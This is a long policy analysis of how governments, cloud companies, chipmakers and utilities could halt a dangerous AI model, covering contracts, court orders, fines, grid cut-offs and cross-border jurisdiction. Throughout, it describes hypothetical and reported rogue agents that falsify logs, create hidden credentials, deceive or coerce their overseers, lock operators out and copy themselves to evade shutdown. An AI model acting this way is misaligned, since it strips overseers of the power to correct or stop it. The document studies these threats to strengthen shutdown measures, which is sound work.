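When a developer cannot or will not stop a model, officials can turn to the companies that supply its servers, network connections and electricity. These companies have practical power over the model regardless of the law. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control of a stopping mechanism its "intervention owner", and note that this may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. For example, a network company could cut off a dangerous agent by blocking its internet address, even if it had never dealt with the firm that built the agent.

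### Who can act, and why they may fail

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible interventions in six levels. Cutting the electricity comes last because it costs the most and is the least precise.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the agent or cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud company | The agent has accounts and passwords that no human knows about |
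| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network companies, internet exchanges, the data centre's landlord | Officials must reach many companies, and one missed connection is enough |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

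In the falsified-logs scenario, the first three rungs all fail. The second fails because the agent has created credentials that nobody has listed. That leaves the data-centre operator, whose customer pays its bills and has records that show nothing wrong.

Failures like these may not be independent. Colgan and colleagues argue that a hostile AI would try to cause them together, by deceiving or coercing the people who could stop it. If each of the first four rungs failed independently in one emergency out of five, all four would fail together in only one out of 625, but that figure could be far too optimistic if an AI were causing the failures. Colgan and colleagues also accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other machines before anyone finds it.

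### The cloud company's contract

A cloud company can cut off a customer by suspending the customer's account. It can then block log-ins and stop the account's servers, storage and network connections. The contract usually already gives the company this right.

The June 2026 customer agreement of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, allows it to suspend "any portion or all" of a customer's services immediately upon notice. AWS must reasonably determine that the customer's use threatens the security of AWS or anyone else, could harm other customers, could expose somebody to liability, or could be fraudulent. AWS could therefore suspend a customer whose AI agent was breaking into hospital computer systems without waiting for a government order.

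AWS can also terminate the contract immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". An official with no statutory power to order a cut-off could therefore request one, and AWS could agree without breaking its contract. A Google clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Emergency Security Issues Clause in Contracts* is narrower. It allows automatic suspension of an account, application or project in a security emergency, but only "to the minimum extent required".

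A customer who objects probably won't get a court to restore service quickly. In January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS suspended Parler, a social network that called itself a conservative alternative to Twitter. AWS said Parler was failing to remove posts that encouraged violence, and gave it little more than a day's notice. Parler sued the morning after it went offline. Ten days later, in *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021), Judge Barbara Rothstein of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to order AWS to reconnect it. Parler claimed it was entitled to 30 days to correct any breach, but the contract let AWS suspend or terminate service immediately.

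Rothstein also noted that the First Amendment's protection of free speech restrains governments, not private companies. If officials had ordered the same suspension, they would probably have had to defend it under the First Amendment. Informal government requests are therefore worrying. Courts can treat a company's act as the government's if officials coerced the company, but the customer may never learn that officials made a request.

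### Precise, but often poorly informed

Microsoft's action against an Israeli military unit in 2025 was much narrower than Parler's suspension. On 6 August the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft (2025) opened a formal review nine days later and hired an outside law firm. The company announced on 25 September (the date given by the digital-rights group EFF) that it had disabled particular subscriptions, including some storage and AI services. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

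Microsoft made this decision without reading the customer's files. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that privacy commitments limited the company to its own business records, and that the *Guardian* had sources with information Microsoft could not access. A cloud company in the same position might see that an AI customer was using a lot of computing power without knowing what the AI was doing.

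Microsoft made its announcement seven weeks after the newspaper's report. The *Guardian*, in an excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reported that the unit appeared to have moved the data within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to AWS. An AI firm with its own copy of the weights could likewise move to another provider, so one cloud company's refusal may do little unless other providers hear about it.

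In July 2025, Microsoft withdrew its services from Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara. Employees of the company, which has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity, could not reach their official email or company data, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). The refinery also reduced its output, but because it was short of storage and ships, not because of the software.

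Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted solely on its "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, S&P Global reported. It also said it had lost access to its own data despite fully paid licences (*The Week's Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court (2025)*). Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services before the scheduled hearing, two days after the court issued notice of the case, according to WorldECR (2025). An American company had disrupted an important Indian business because of how it read a European law. If a hospital or refinery depended on a foreign company's AI, a similar decision could endanger people in a country whose government had no say in it.

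### Mistakes and conflicts of interest

On 19 May 2026 an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended many accounts, including that of Railway, which hosts other firms' software. Google restored Railway's access within about ten minutes, but *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes an outage of roughly eight hours. Engineers had to recover the disks, servers and network connections separately.

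The outage also spread to programs Railway was running on its own machines and on AWS. Those programs kept working, but the system that directed internet traffic to them was on Google Cloud. When the stored directions expired, users could no longer reach the programs. Officials planning a narrow halt would need to know about such dependencies in advance, because suspending one account can disable services on another company's computers.

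Google did not publicly explain the suspension, according to InfoQ (2026). The company had made another serious mistake of this kind in 2024, when Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, leaving its 615,000 members unable to log in to their accounts (The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024)).

Cloud companies also have their own interests in the AI industry. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and all three develop their own AI models. A cloud company could suspend a developer to help a competing model, or be slow to suspend one because it owns shares in the developer or receives billions of dollars in fees from it.

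Parler similarly accused AWS of wanting to help Twitter. Rothstein found the evidence "dwindlingly slight", partly because AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service and so could not have suspended it. That ruling would not settle a case in which the cloud company sold a rival model. An AI developer might still struggle to prove a commercial motive, since a real security risk and a commercial advantage can coexist.

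### Can a chipmaker stop the chips it has sold?

Chipmakers do not appear on the ladder because Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, says it cannot remotely disable its chips. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argues that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. The company notes that its processors are also in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

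Nvidia has a commercial reason to deny that a switch exists, because foreign customers might stop buying its chips if they thought there was one. PC Gamer reports that China's Cyberspace Administration had already summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained a backdoor. But those customers would punish Nvidia severely if somebody found a switch after this denial, so the denial is probably true. The company could still refuse to supply new chips or technical support, which might hurt a data centre over several months but would not stop a model already running.

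GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* similarly notes that a cloud company can change or end a customer's access at any time, whereas a seller cannot influence how a buyer uses exported chips.

American lawmakers have concentrated on tracking chips rather than disabling them. The Chip Security Act of May 2025 would require tracking to prevent smuggling, but it left room for later measures such as remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department would have to make companies either track the location of their exported AI chips or keep checking the stock, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

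Companies might satisfy the requirement through inspections, written assurances or a signal that a chip sends when it comes online. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him chip tracking was feasible (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

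Nvidia has since taken a partial step on its own by requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States, from 30 November, to install its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 processors and estimates their location partly from how long messages take to travel. If a reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light covers only 3,000 kilometres in that time and the message has to travel both ways.

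Officials could use tracking to find out which foreign data centre to call, but it does not give Nvidia a way to halt the chips. It also would not help in the falsified-logs scenario, where the data centre is American and the chips never left the country.

Chipmakers could build off-switches into future chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes placing thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit would check for a digitally signed licence and block unauthorised use, and a new random number would prevent anyone from reusing an old licence. Having so many circuits is meant to stop an attacker from defeating the system by physically tampering with some of them.

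Whoever signed the licences could then stop chips around the world, including those in hospitals. Castro (2024) objects in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI* that the added cost would make American chips less competitive and that users at home and abroad would fear a unilateral shutdown by the US government. China's reaction to a mere suspicion about the H20 supports the second point. A mandate would also not cover the millions of chips already in use.

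### Utilities and the Texas cut-off law

Electricity companies can disconnect a data centre, and some states have begun to write rules for doing so. Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers very large users, generally those that need at least 75 megawatts. Users that connect to the grid from 2026 must have arrangements that let utilities reduce or cut their supply when the state is so short of electricity that it has to start disconnecting customers.

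Texas legislators were concerned about blackouts, not dangerous AI. GCN's *States consider emergency cutoffs as AI strains power grid* (2025) connects the law to a winter storm in which power failures killed dozens of people, and says it is meant to keep homes and hospitals supplied with power. It reports that two other grid operators were considering similar rules: PJM, which serves 65 million people in 13 states, and the Southwest Power Pool in the Great Plains.

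Because of this purpose, the grid operator makes the decision by comparing electricity supply with demand, and does not need to know what a customer's computers are doing. On a mild night with plenty of power, a rogue agent would give the operator no reason to use the Texas rules. During a heatwave, the operator might cut off a harmless data centre and leave the agent's data centre running.

The rules could still help carry out a shutdown that someone else had lawfully ordered, because they require utilities and data centres to prepare for disconnection. Backup power would limit the effect of disconnection. Federal energy powers over a single customer remain untested. Officials would also need to know which hospitals or emergency services use a data centre's servers. Utilities could collect this information when the data centre asks for a connection and update it when its major customers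 change.

### A duty to obey, a right to refuse or a right to act alone

A legal duty to obey would keep a shutdown from depending on each company's goodwill. Cloud companies and data-centre operators earn money from the customer they would have to disconnect, so some will hesitate. They also lack the evidence to judge many of these emergencies. If Microsoft cannot read a customer's files, it is poorly placed to overrule an official who has received reports from the agent's victims.

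However, the official may be wrong, or may be acting for political reasons. Foreign customers would worry that a duty to obey Washington could leave them without essential services. In Europe's debate about American technology, Lawfare distinguishes the fear of a "kill switch", by which the US government could cut off access or updates, from the fear of a "long arm", by which it could compel companies to hand over data. A statutory duty would make the fear of a kill switch more concrete. But the June order against Anthropic took models away from foreigners without any such statute, so a narrow law that limited other uses of the power might reassure foreign customers.

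A general right to refuse shutdown orders would go too far, because a single reluctant company could keep a dangerous agent running while it argued. Supporters of such a right can still argue that these companies see consequences officials overlook. An engineer might know that the servers on a list also run a hospital's records, or that closing one account would make programs elsewhere unreachable, as happened at Railway. The company may also suspect that the order is forged.

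A right to object briefly would provide most of the benefit. Within a time set by law, the company could check that the order was authentic, warn of a specific danger to life and propose a narrower way to achieve the same result. If the official confirmed the order, the company would have to carry it out but could challenge it afterwards.

Cloud companies' contracts already give them a broad right to act alone, and taking it away would be a mistake. In July, Hugging Face protected its own systems long before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A cloud company that sees an attack leaving its servers should be able to stop it at once. But private companies could also use this right to make decisions that belong to governments, as Microsoft arguably did with Nayara, or to suspend a rival on a weak pretext.

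The law could therefore let them stop an immediate threat to their own systems or to other people, using the narrowest suspension that works. They would have to tell the customer why, preserve the customer's data and report any suspension of a critical service to a regulator within hours. If a company had a stake in the customer or sold a competing model, the regulator should decide quickly whether the suspension could continue.

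Utilities have a much weaker case for acting alone. They can see how much electricity a building uses but not which program is dangerous, so they should disconnect a customer over its AI only on an official's order. They would keep their existing powers to protect the grid. For chipmakers the question is mostly hypothetical, but a company that gained the ability to shut off its chips remotely should not have the sole right to use it. It would have thousands of customers and know almost nothing about what most of them were running.

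### Who pays for a mistaken cut-off

At present, the customer would bear most of the cost of a wrongful suspension. AWS's agreement excludes liability for lost profits and for the unavailability of its services, as far as the law allows. It also generally limits damages to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A medical software firm that pays AWS $20,000 a month and loses $3 million to a wrongful suspension could recover at most $240,000, and the exclusions might leave it with nothing.

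In the Parler case, Rothstein thought the argument for an emergency court order was weaker because Parler had admitted that damages could compensate for much of its harm. That reasoning is a poor fit for customers whose contracts rule out most damages, as these terms do. Such customers need the emergency order more, since winning the lawsuit later may not bring them much money.

The limits also mean that a cloud company loses little by wrongly suspending a small customer, which may make it careless. But it could lose an enormous amount of business by suspending a frontier developer, even if it was right to do so. The contract does not bind outsiders, so a patient harmed when a hospital's software stopped might still sue the cloud company for negligence. Fear of such claims could delay a justified halt.

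Immunity for obeying an authenticated order would remove that fear. Congress could adapt the protection in the Federal Power Act's grid-emergency section, which does not extend to gross negligence. Congress should also protect a company that waits a few minutes to verify the order. If companies were protected only when they obeyed, they would have a reason to follow even an obvious forgery.

Companies that suspend service on their own initiative should have less protection, because nobody else has checked their judgement. They could keep immunity if they had reasonable evidence of an immediate threat and kept the suspension narrow. A company that cut off a hospital because of a careless automated rule would have to pay damages, whatever its contract said.

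If a company is immune from lawsuits for obeying a mistaken government order, its customers have nobody to sue unless the government accepts responsibility. A public fund could compensate them for direct losses and perhaps a limited share of lost profits. Having to pay compensation might make officials more cautious about ordering a halt when lives are at risk, though the money would come from the public budget rather than from the official who signed the order. Without compensation, a small firm could go bankrupt because of a decision made to protect everyone else.

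## Making an operator obey a shutdown order

Immunity and compensation make it easier for a company to obey a shutdown order, but some AI systems will keep running anyway. The operator may refuse, officials may be unable to find it, or its AI system may have deceived it or taken over its computers. A large fine may persuade an operator that refuses, but it won't work on one that an AI agent has locked out of its servers.

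### Why an operator may not comply

An operator that **refuses** understands the order and could carry it out. Its managers may think the order is unlawful or that obeying it would lose them too much business. Legal pressure suits this case because the managers can change their minds. In June, Anthropic spent most of a day resisting an informal request, then obeyed a binding order within five hours.

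An operator that **cannot comply** needs technical help more than threats of punishment. OpenAI wanted to stop its escaped research model in September, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for hours. Axios notes that very strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", and an operator acting in good faith might miss a copy. Sometimes an operator can comply only by shutting down more than the order covers. Officials should therefore ask what the operator can stop before they insist on exact terms.

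If officials cannot find the operator, they first need information to identify it. Hugging Face could see the July attack on its systems but could not tell who was behind it. Investigators can demand billing records from cloud companies and trace internet addresses while the victims block the traffic they can see.

A deceived or compromised operator may honestly reply that nothing is wrong. Officials should show the operator evidence that the AI system could not have altered, such as a hospital's own network records. They should also deliver the order by telephone or in person, since an AI system that controls the operator's email could read or delete it.

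An operator's reasons for refusing a shutdown order can change within a day. A firm may refuse at first because falsified logs have convinced it that its agent is safe. It may then accept from a hospital's records that the agent is dangerous, but still refuse to stop it because a customer has paid for the work.

### The Brown University scenario

The operator in the falsified-logs scenario is a hacking firm that has been deceived. The scenario comes from the white paper by Colgan and colleagues, which Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published in October 2026. The firm has fine-tuned a closed frontier model (trained it further for a special purpose), and the resulting agent adapts faster than the people defending its victims.

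Colgan and colleagues chose to study a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify because they think this is when a power cut would be most useful. Even then, they find no lawful way to cut the power quickly, and they call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop" to action through the courts.

The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of physically locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

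Speed matters because the damage grows while officials argue. Suppose the agent broke into 300 organisations in four weeks, or about 11 a day, and continued at that rate. It would break into about 21 more if officials waited two days for a court order, and more than 600 if they waited 60 days for a penalty.

The scenario is invented, so it can reveal gaps in the law but not how often officials would face them. It also assumes that the agent cannot quickly move to other machines. If it could, every remedy that depends on a particular building would be weaker.

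### Seven tools, from fines to seizure

American officials could use seven tools against an operator that did not stop. The times in the table are rough estimates for a contested case in which officials know where the system is running.

| Tool | Legal basis | Time to take effect | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | AI Kill Switch Act, if Congress passes it | Weeks or months | Homeland Security officials and the operator |
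| Injunction | A civil suit under the Act or an existing law, such as the one on fraud | Hours to several days | Justice Department, a judge and the operator |
| Contempt | Federal courts' power to punish disobedience | Days after the operator disobeys | A judge and the operator |
| Order to a third party | All Writs Act | Hours to days after a judge has the case | A judge and the data centre or cloud company |
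| Network disconnection | A court order, or section 706 in a war or threat of war | Hours for one connection, perhaps days for all | The data centre's owner, or every network company serving the site |
| Power cut | Federal Power Act, untested for this purpose | Days or longer, plus the time that backup power lasts | Energy secretary, utility and whoever controls the generators |
| Physical seizure | A search warrant, or an emergency entry without one | Hours to days | Usually a judge, then federal agents and technicians |

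Officials do not have to try the tools in this sequence. Against the agent in the Brown scenario, they would be wise to skip the fine and go straight to a judge.

### The arithmetic of a $20 million fine

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would allow a civil penalty of up to $20 million for each day that a company disobeys a shutdown order. It covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous year. A company at that threshold earns about $1.37 million a day, so the maximum penalty is almost 15 times its daily revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, and the same penalty is about 15 per cent of that.

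| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | Maximum daily penalty compared with daily revenue | Maximum penalty for 60 days compared with annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.37 million | 14.6 times | 240% |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | Equal | 16% |
| $50 billion | $137 million | 15% | 2.4% |

A company deciding whether to obey would care more about lost profit than lost revenue. Suppose the largest company in the table would lose 40 cents of profit for every dollar of lost revenue. Stopping everything would then cost it $55 million a day, and disobeying would cost at most $20 million. If the company considered nothing else, it would save at least $35 million a day by letting the model run.

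In reality, an operator would also have to consider lawsuits from victims, angry customers and its relations with the government. But a penalty is badly designed if it could ruin the smallest covered company and the largest could afford it. The largest companies probably run the models that most people depend on.

Congress could tie the penalty to turnover, as the European Union does. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of annual turnover would be $1.5 billion for the $50 billion company, equal to 75 days of the American penalty. For a company with a turnover of $500 million, the EU maximum would be €15 million, roughly one day of the American penalty. If Congress charged a percentage of turnover for each day of disobedience, the penalty would rise with both the company's size and the length of its disobedience.

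The American penalty would also come too late to force a shutdown that day, because the secretary could impose it only after reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It could then cover the days before the hearing, and the amount would depend on factors such as the company's culpability and good faith. The fine could still deter disobedience, since a manager who expected to pay $20 million for every day of delay might obey at once. But it would do little to deter a manager who sincerely believed that the government had the wrong company.

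The bill further weakens the penalty by not counting a violation if a technical defect caused it and the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a gap in the company's records. But if the off-switch failed, a company could discover the fault on the first day, repair it on the 29th day and argue that it owed nothing, even though the model had been running throughout. Congress should exclude violations of emergency orders from this exemption, but let the secretary reduce the fine for a company that had tested its switch and tried every other way to shut the model down.

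The bill contains no criminal penalties. The export order against Anthropic carried both civil and criminal penalties, which may partly explain why the company obeyed so quickly. Unlike a fine paid by the company, a criminal charge can be brought against the executive who makes the decision.

### Injunctions and contempt

The bill offers a faster way to enforce compliance than its penalties. If the Homeland Security secretary believes a violation is occurring or about to occur, the secretary may refer the case to the attorney general, who can sue in federal district court for "appropriate relief". That would presumably include an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The bill does not require an administrative hearing first.

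Federal judges can grant a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side if sworn evidence shows that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise occur. The order generally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. A well-prepared government lawyer might get one within hours, but finding witnesses and explaining an unfamiliar AI system could easily take days.

A judge's order may be especially useful when false logs have deceived the operator. Managers might dismiss an official's call because their logs look normal, but they would probably take a judge's order more seriously. The firm could still offer those logs as evidence at the later hearing, and the government would need the victims' records to show that the logs were false.

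Without the AI Kill Switch Act, the government would need another legal basis for its suit. One existing statute lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a continuing fraud. In 2011 the Justice Department used this power, among others, against Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers that stole financial information. The court let the government replace the criminals' control servers and send the infected computers a command that stopped the malicious program.

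Coreflood is an encouraging precedent because the court acted before anyone had identified the criminals. But people designed Coreflood to steal, whereas nobody at the firm in the Brown scenario intends to defraud anyone, and an AI agent is not a person who can commit fraud under the statute. The government's case would be stronger once officials had shown the managers what the agent was doing, because managers who then let it continue could no longer say they did not know.

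If the operator disobeys an injunction, the judge can hold it in **contempt of court**. The judge can then impose a fine that grows until the operator complies, or jail a responsible manager. In 2008 the US government asked a court to fine Yahoo at least $250,000 a day for resisting a surveillance order, with the amount doubling every week, and Yahoo complied. The daily fine would not have passed $20 million until the eighth week, so an escalating fine needs to start high in an emergency.

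Contempt of court works only on people who can obey. Someone who cannot comply has a defence, and jailing an engineer would not restore a password that the AI has changed. In a lockout like the one in the Washington Examiner article, the judge should order somebody else to act.

### Orders to somebody else

The All Writs Act of 1789 allows federal courts to issue orders that help them carry out their other decisions. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to uphold an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers suspects dialled. The Court found that the company was closely enough connected to the case, that its help was necessary, and that the order did not burden it unreasonably.

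An order to a data centre to disconnect one customer's machines would fit this precedent well, because data centres disconnect customers in their ordinary business and the government could pay the cost. Making a company invent a new way of stopping an agent would be harder. In 2016 Apple resisted an order to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, and the government dropped the case after getting into the phone by other means. The higher courts never settled how much new engineering a judge can demand.

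The All Writs Act supplements a court's existing authority, so officials would first need a warrant, an injunction or another valid proceeding. The Act would also be hard to use if officials did not know which data centre held the agent. If they did know, it would probably be the best tool for the Brown scenario, because the data centre's staff could unplug the right machines in minutes without the firm's cooperation or its logs.

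### Networks, electricity and physical seizure

Cutting a data centre's **network connections** would stop the agent from sending new commands to its victims, but the agent could keep running, and programs it had already placed on other machines might continue their work. Officials would also have to have every connection cut. If a site had five network providers and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of complying within a day, the chance of all five complying in time would be only 77 per cent.

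The owner of the data centre could often solve this problem by disconnecting the customer's cables inside the building. That would also spare the other customers there. An order to the owner should therefore normally come before separate orders to the network companies.

The same owner can defeat an **electricity** cut by running generators, although a cut seems more decisive. The Energy Department's emergency orders depend on owners being able to do this. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an October order that authorised a power distributor to direct large customers to their backup supplies.

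To turn the computers off, officials would have to both cut the grid connection and stop the generators. An owner of the data centre who agreed to stop the generators could also switch off the right machines, which would make the grid cut unnecessary. If the owner refused, officials would have to wait for the fuel to run out, block deliveries or send people to the site. Cutting the grid connection might therefore give the agent hours or days of warning.

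Disconnecting data centres from the grid may also become a less effective way to enforce a shutdown. *Clean energy’s role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026) reports that developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centres by October 2026. Developers may never build many of these plants, but a utility cannot disconnect a data centre that has its own plant and no grid connection. Officials would need an order against whoever runs the plant or supplies its gas.

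Disconnecting many data centres at once would also endanger other electricity users. A grid must keep supply and demand in balance, and a sudden fall in demand leaves it with too much power. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) describes how Virginia's grid lost more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre demand in 2026. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) compares this with an earlier loss that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation investigated in 2024. Grid operators would need time to stage a society-wide cut, so an official could not safely order every large data centre off the grid at the same moment.

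Legal problems would cause further delay. The rules governing the grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people far away, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026). A court might eventually order the disconnection, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. A utility might also fear that the data centre or other customers would sue if it acted without clear authority.

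**Physical seizure** does not require the operator's consent. With a warrant, federal agents could enter the data centre and take or switch off the machines. If waiting for a warrant would put lives in immediate danger, they might be able to enter without one, but would have to defend that decision in court later. They would need someone to identify the right equipment. They could first guard and disconnect the machines, which might preserve evidence that a hurried removal would destroy.

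Seizing hardware can easily harm bystanders. In 2009 the FBI took servers from a data-centre company in Dallas during a fraud investigation. The company's chief executive said that about 50 businesses lost access to their email and data. If one of them had been a hospital, the seizure might have endangered patients.

Seizing machines in several places also takes careful planning. In 2011 Microsoft obtained a court order against Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. US marshals accompanied the company's representatives as they took servers from hosting companies in seven cities, about five weeks after Microsoft filed suit. Much of that time went into coordinating the raids so that the criminals could not move their operation. Such coordination would be much harder against an AI agent that could move within minutes.

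### Do the proposals neglect execution?

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to have a working off-switch and would subject them to audits, fines and lawsuits, so Colgan and colleagues' charge that current proposals neglect how a shutdown would be carried out is unfair to that part of the bill. Supporters praised the bill for addressing this problem. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said no existing law guarantees that companies can "actually shut a system down", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

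The AI Emergency Button Acts are an even clearer exception, since they deal with the mechanism and leave out the government's decision.

The criticism is much stronger when the developer cannot stop the system. The AI Kill Switch Act would not let the secretary order a data centre, network company or utility to stop somebody else's agent unless the Act also covered that company. It would not require officials to keep a list of emergency contacts or practise a shutdown. The duty to audit would begin only after a company confirmed that it had obeyed. If a company sent no confirmation, the secretary could still investigate and issue subpoenas, but the bill would not require an inspection.

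In the Brown scenario, the bill would therefore name an official to make the decision and probably give that official nobody useful to command.

The proposals have not settled the decision to order a shutdown either, as Klaassen and Frazier argue. The Brown paper itself says that earlier measures can fail if people disagree about whether an AI system is out of control. Better enforcement would not help during that disagreement, because there would be no order to enforce.

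The criticism identifies a real gap, but that gap does not justify delaying the decision about who may order a shutdown. A judge needs to know that the official had authority before ordering a data centre's operator to cooperate. The operator also needs to know that it can safely obey.

Congress could close much of the gap by letting a judge issue one emergency order to everyone who can stop the system, including the operator, the data centre and the network companies. The order could expire after 72 hours unless the government defended it at a hearing. It should name particular machines or accounts where possible and require the least disruptive measure that would work. A judge should be available at night, and officials could prepare the standard parts of the application in advance.

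CISA, the cybersecurity agency that would administer the Act, could also test the arrangements once a year. It could call a data centre without warning and ask the staff to authenticate a practice order and disconnect a test machine. If nobody answered, or the staff could not find the machine, the agency would know what to fix before an emergency.

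## Halting AI that runs in several countries

A US judge can order a data centre in Virginia to disconnect a machine running an AI model. If another copy of the model runs in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi, the judge has no power over the data centre there, and the local government may want to keep the model running. A halt across borders therefore depends on which states have power over the machines and whether those states agree to stop the model.

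### Where the computing power is

An estimated 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI.

In *人工智能计算主权*, a study of who controls AI infrastructure, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu examined nine cloud companies with roughly 70 per cent of the global market. They found AI chips in 132 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres) across 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

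| Location | Share of AI computing power since 2022 | Cloud regions with AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 26 |
| China | About 10% | 22 |
| Everywhere else | About 18% | 84, including 27 in the EU |

If the United States halted every AI data centre on its soil, it would stop most of the world's AI computing but leave 106 of these 132 regions running. Many of those 106 are small. The Carnegie Endowment finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. But an escaped agent needs far less hardware than a training run, so a small site abroad could be enough to keep it running.

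### Territory, company and chips

Hawkins and colleagues distinguish between the country a data centre is in, the country its owner comes from, and the country whose companies supplied its chips. Location, ownership and chip supply each give a government a different way to exert control over the AI running there.

A government can send police to a data centre on its **territory** or order the local utility to cut the power, whoever owns the machines. International law also allows a state to claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. If an AI agent running abroad were attacking a country's hospitals, that country could therefore claim a right to stop it, but its police could not enter the foreign data centre.

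**Nationality** lets a government give orders to its own companies wherever they operate. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 projects outside the United States and found that American firms ran 48 per cent of them by value. If that share also held for the 28 per cent of computing power outside the country, Washington would have a claim over about 85 per cent of the world's total through territory or nationality. This figure is rough because the project data end in 2024 and include data centres that were only planned.

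European governments already know that another country's legal claims can reach data stored within their borders. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, can compel US companies to hand over data they store abroad. In June 2025, Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that it could not guarantee to protect data in France from US authorities, according to the newsletter article *Sovereign Compute*.

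**Control of the chips** works slowly. The US government can refuse licences for new chips, but Nvidia says it cannot switch off those it has already sold. This control is also weakening in China, where Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*). Washington therefore has little influence in China through chips, and its influence through territory and companies is also weakest there.

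A government with a legal claim over an AI system may not be able to control it in practice. Liu and Turobov (2026) warn in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its operations is enough to establish that a government controls an activity. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) points out that even a government that owns a "sovereign" system may depend on a foreign supplier's software or access keys.

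### An American model in a Gulf data centre

Suppose an American developer serves its model to hospitals in the United Arab Emirates from a data centre in Abu Dhabi. A local company owns the building, and the chips come from Nvidia. The US government orders the developer to stop the model worldwide. The Emirati government thinks the evidence for the shutdown is weak and orders the developer to keep serving the hospitals.

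If the US government ordered a California developer to halt a model running in the United Arab Emirates, and the Emirati government wanted to keep it running, the US would probably prevail. The developer's engineers could remotely cancel the model's permission to run, and the company's executives could face prosecution if they refused. Emirati police could seize the servers, but to keep the model running they would need a usable copy of the weights and people who could run it. If the developer had encrypted the weights and kept the key in California, the seized servers would not give them a usable copy.

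Now suppose the Emirati government wants the halt and Washington objects. Officials in Abu Dhabi could have the machines disconnected that day. But the developer's software might automatically send the hospitals' requests to servers in another country, so the government would also have to block that connection. The government could not stop the model for users elsewhere.

Nationality is therefore a better legal basis than territory for ordering a service withdrawn everywhere, while territory is better for stopping a particular site. Both results change if the Emirati company has its own copy of the weights. The American developer could not turn that copy off, so the US government would have to persuade the Emirati government or threaten to withhold future chips.

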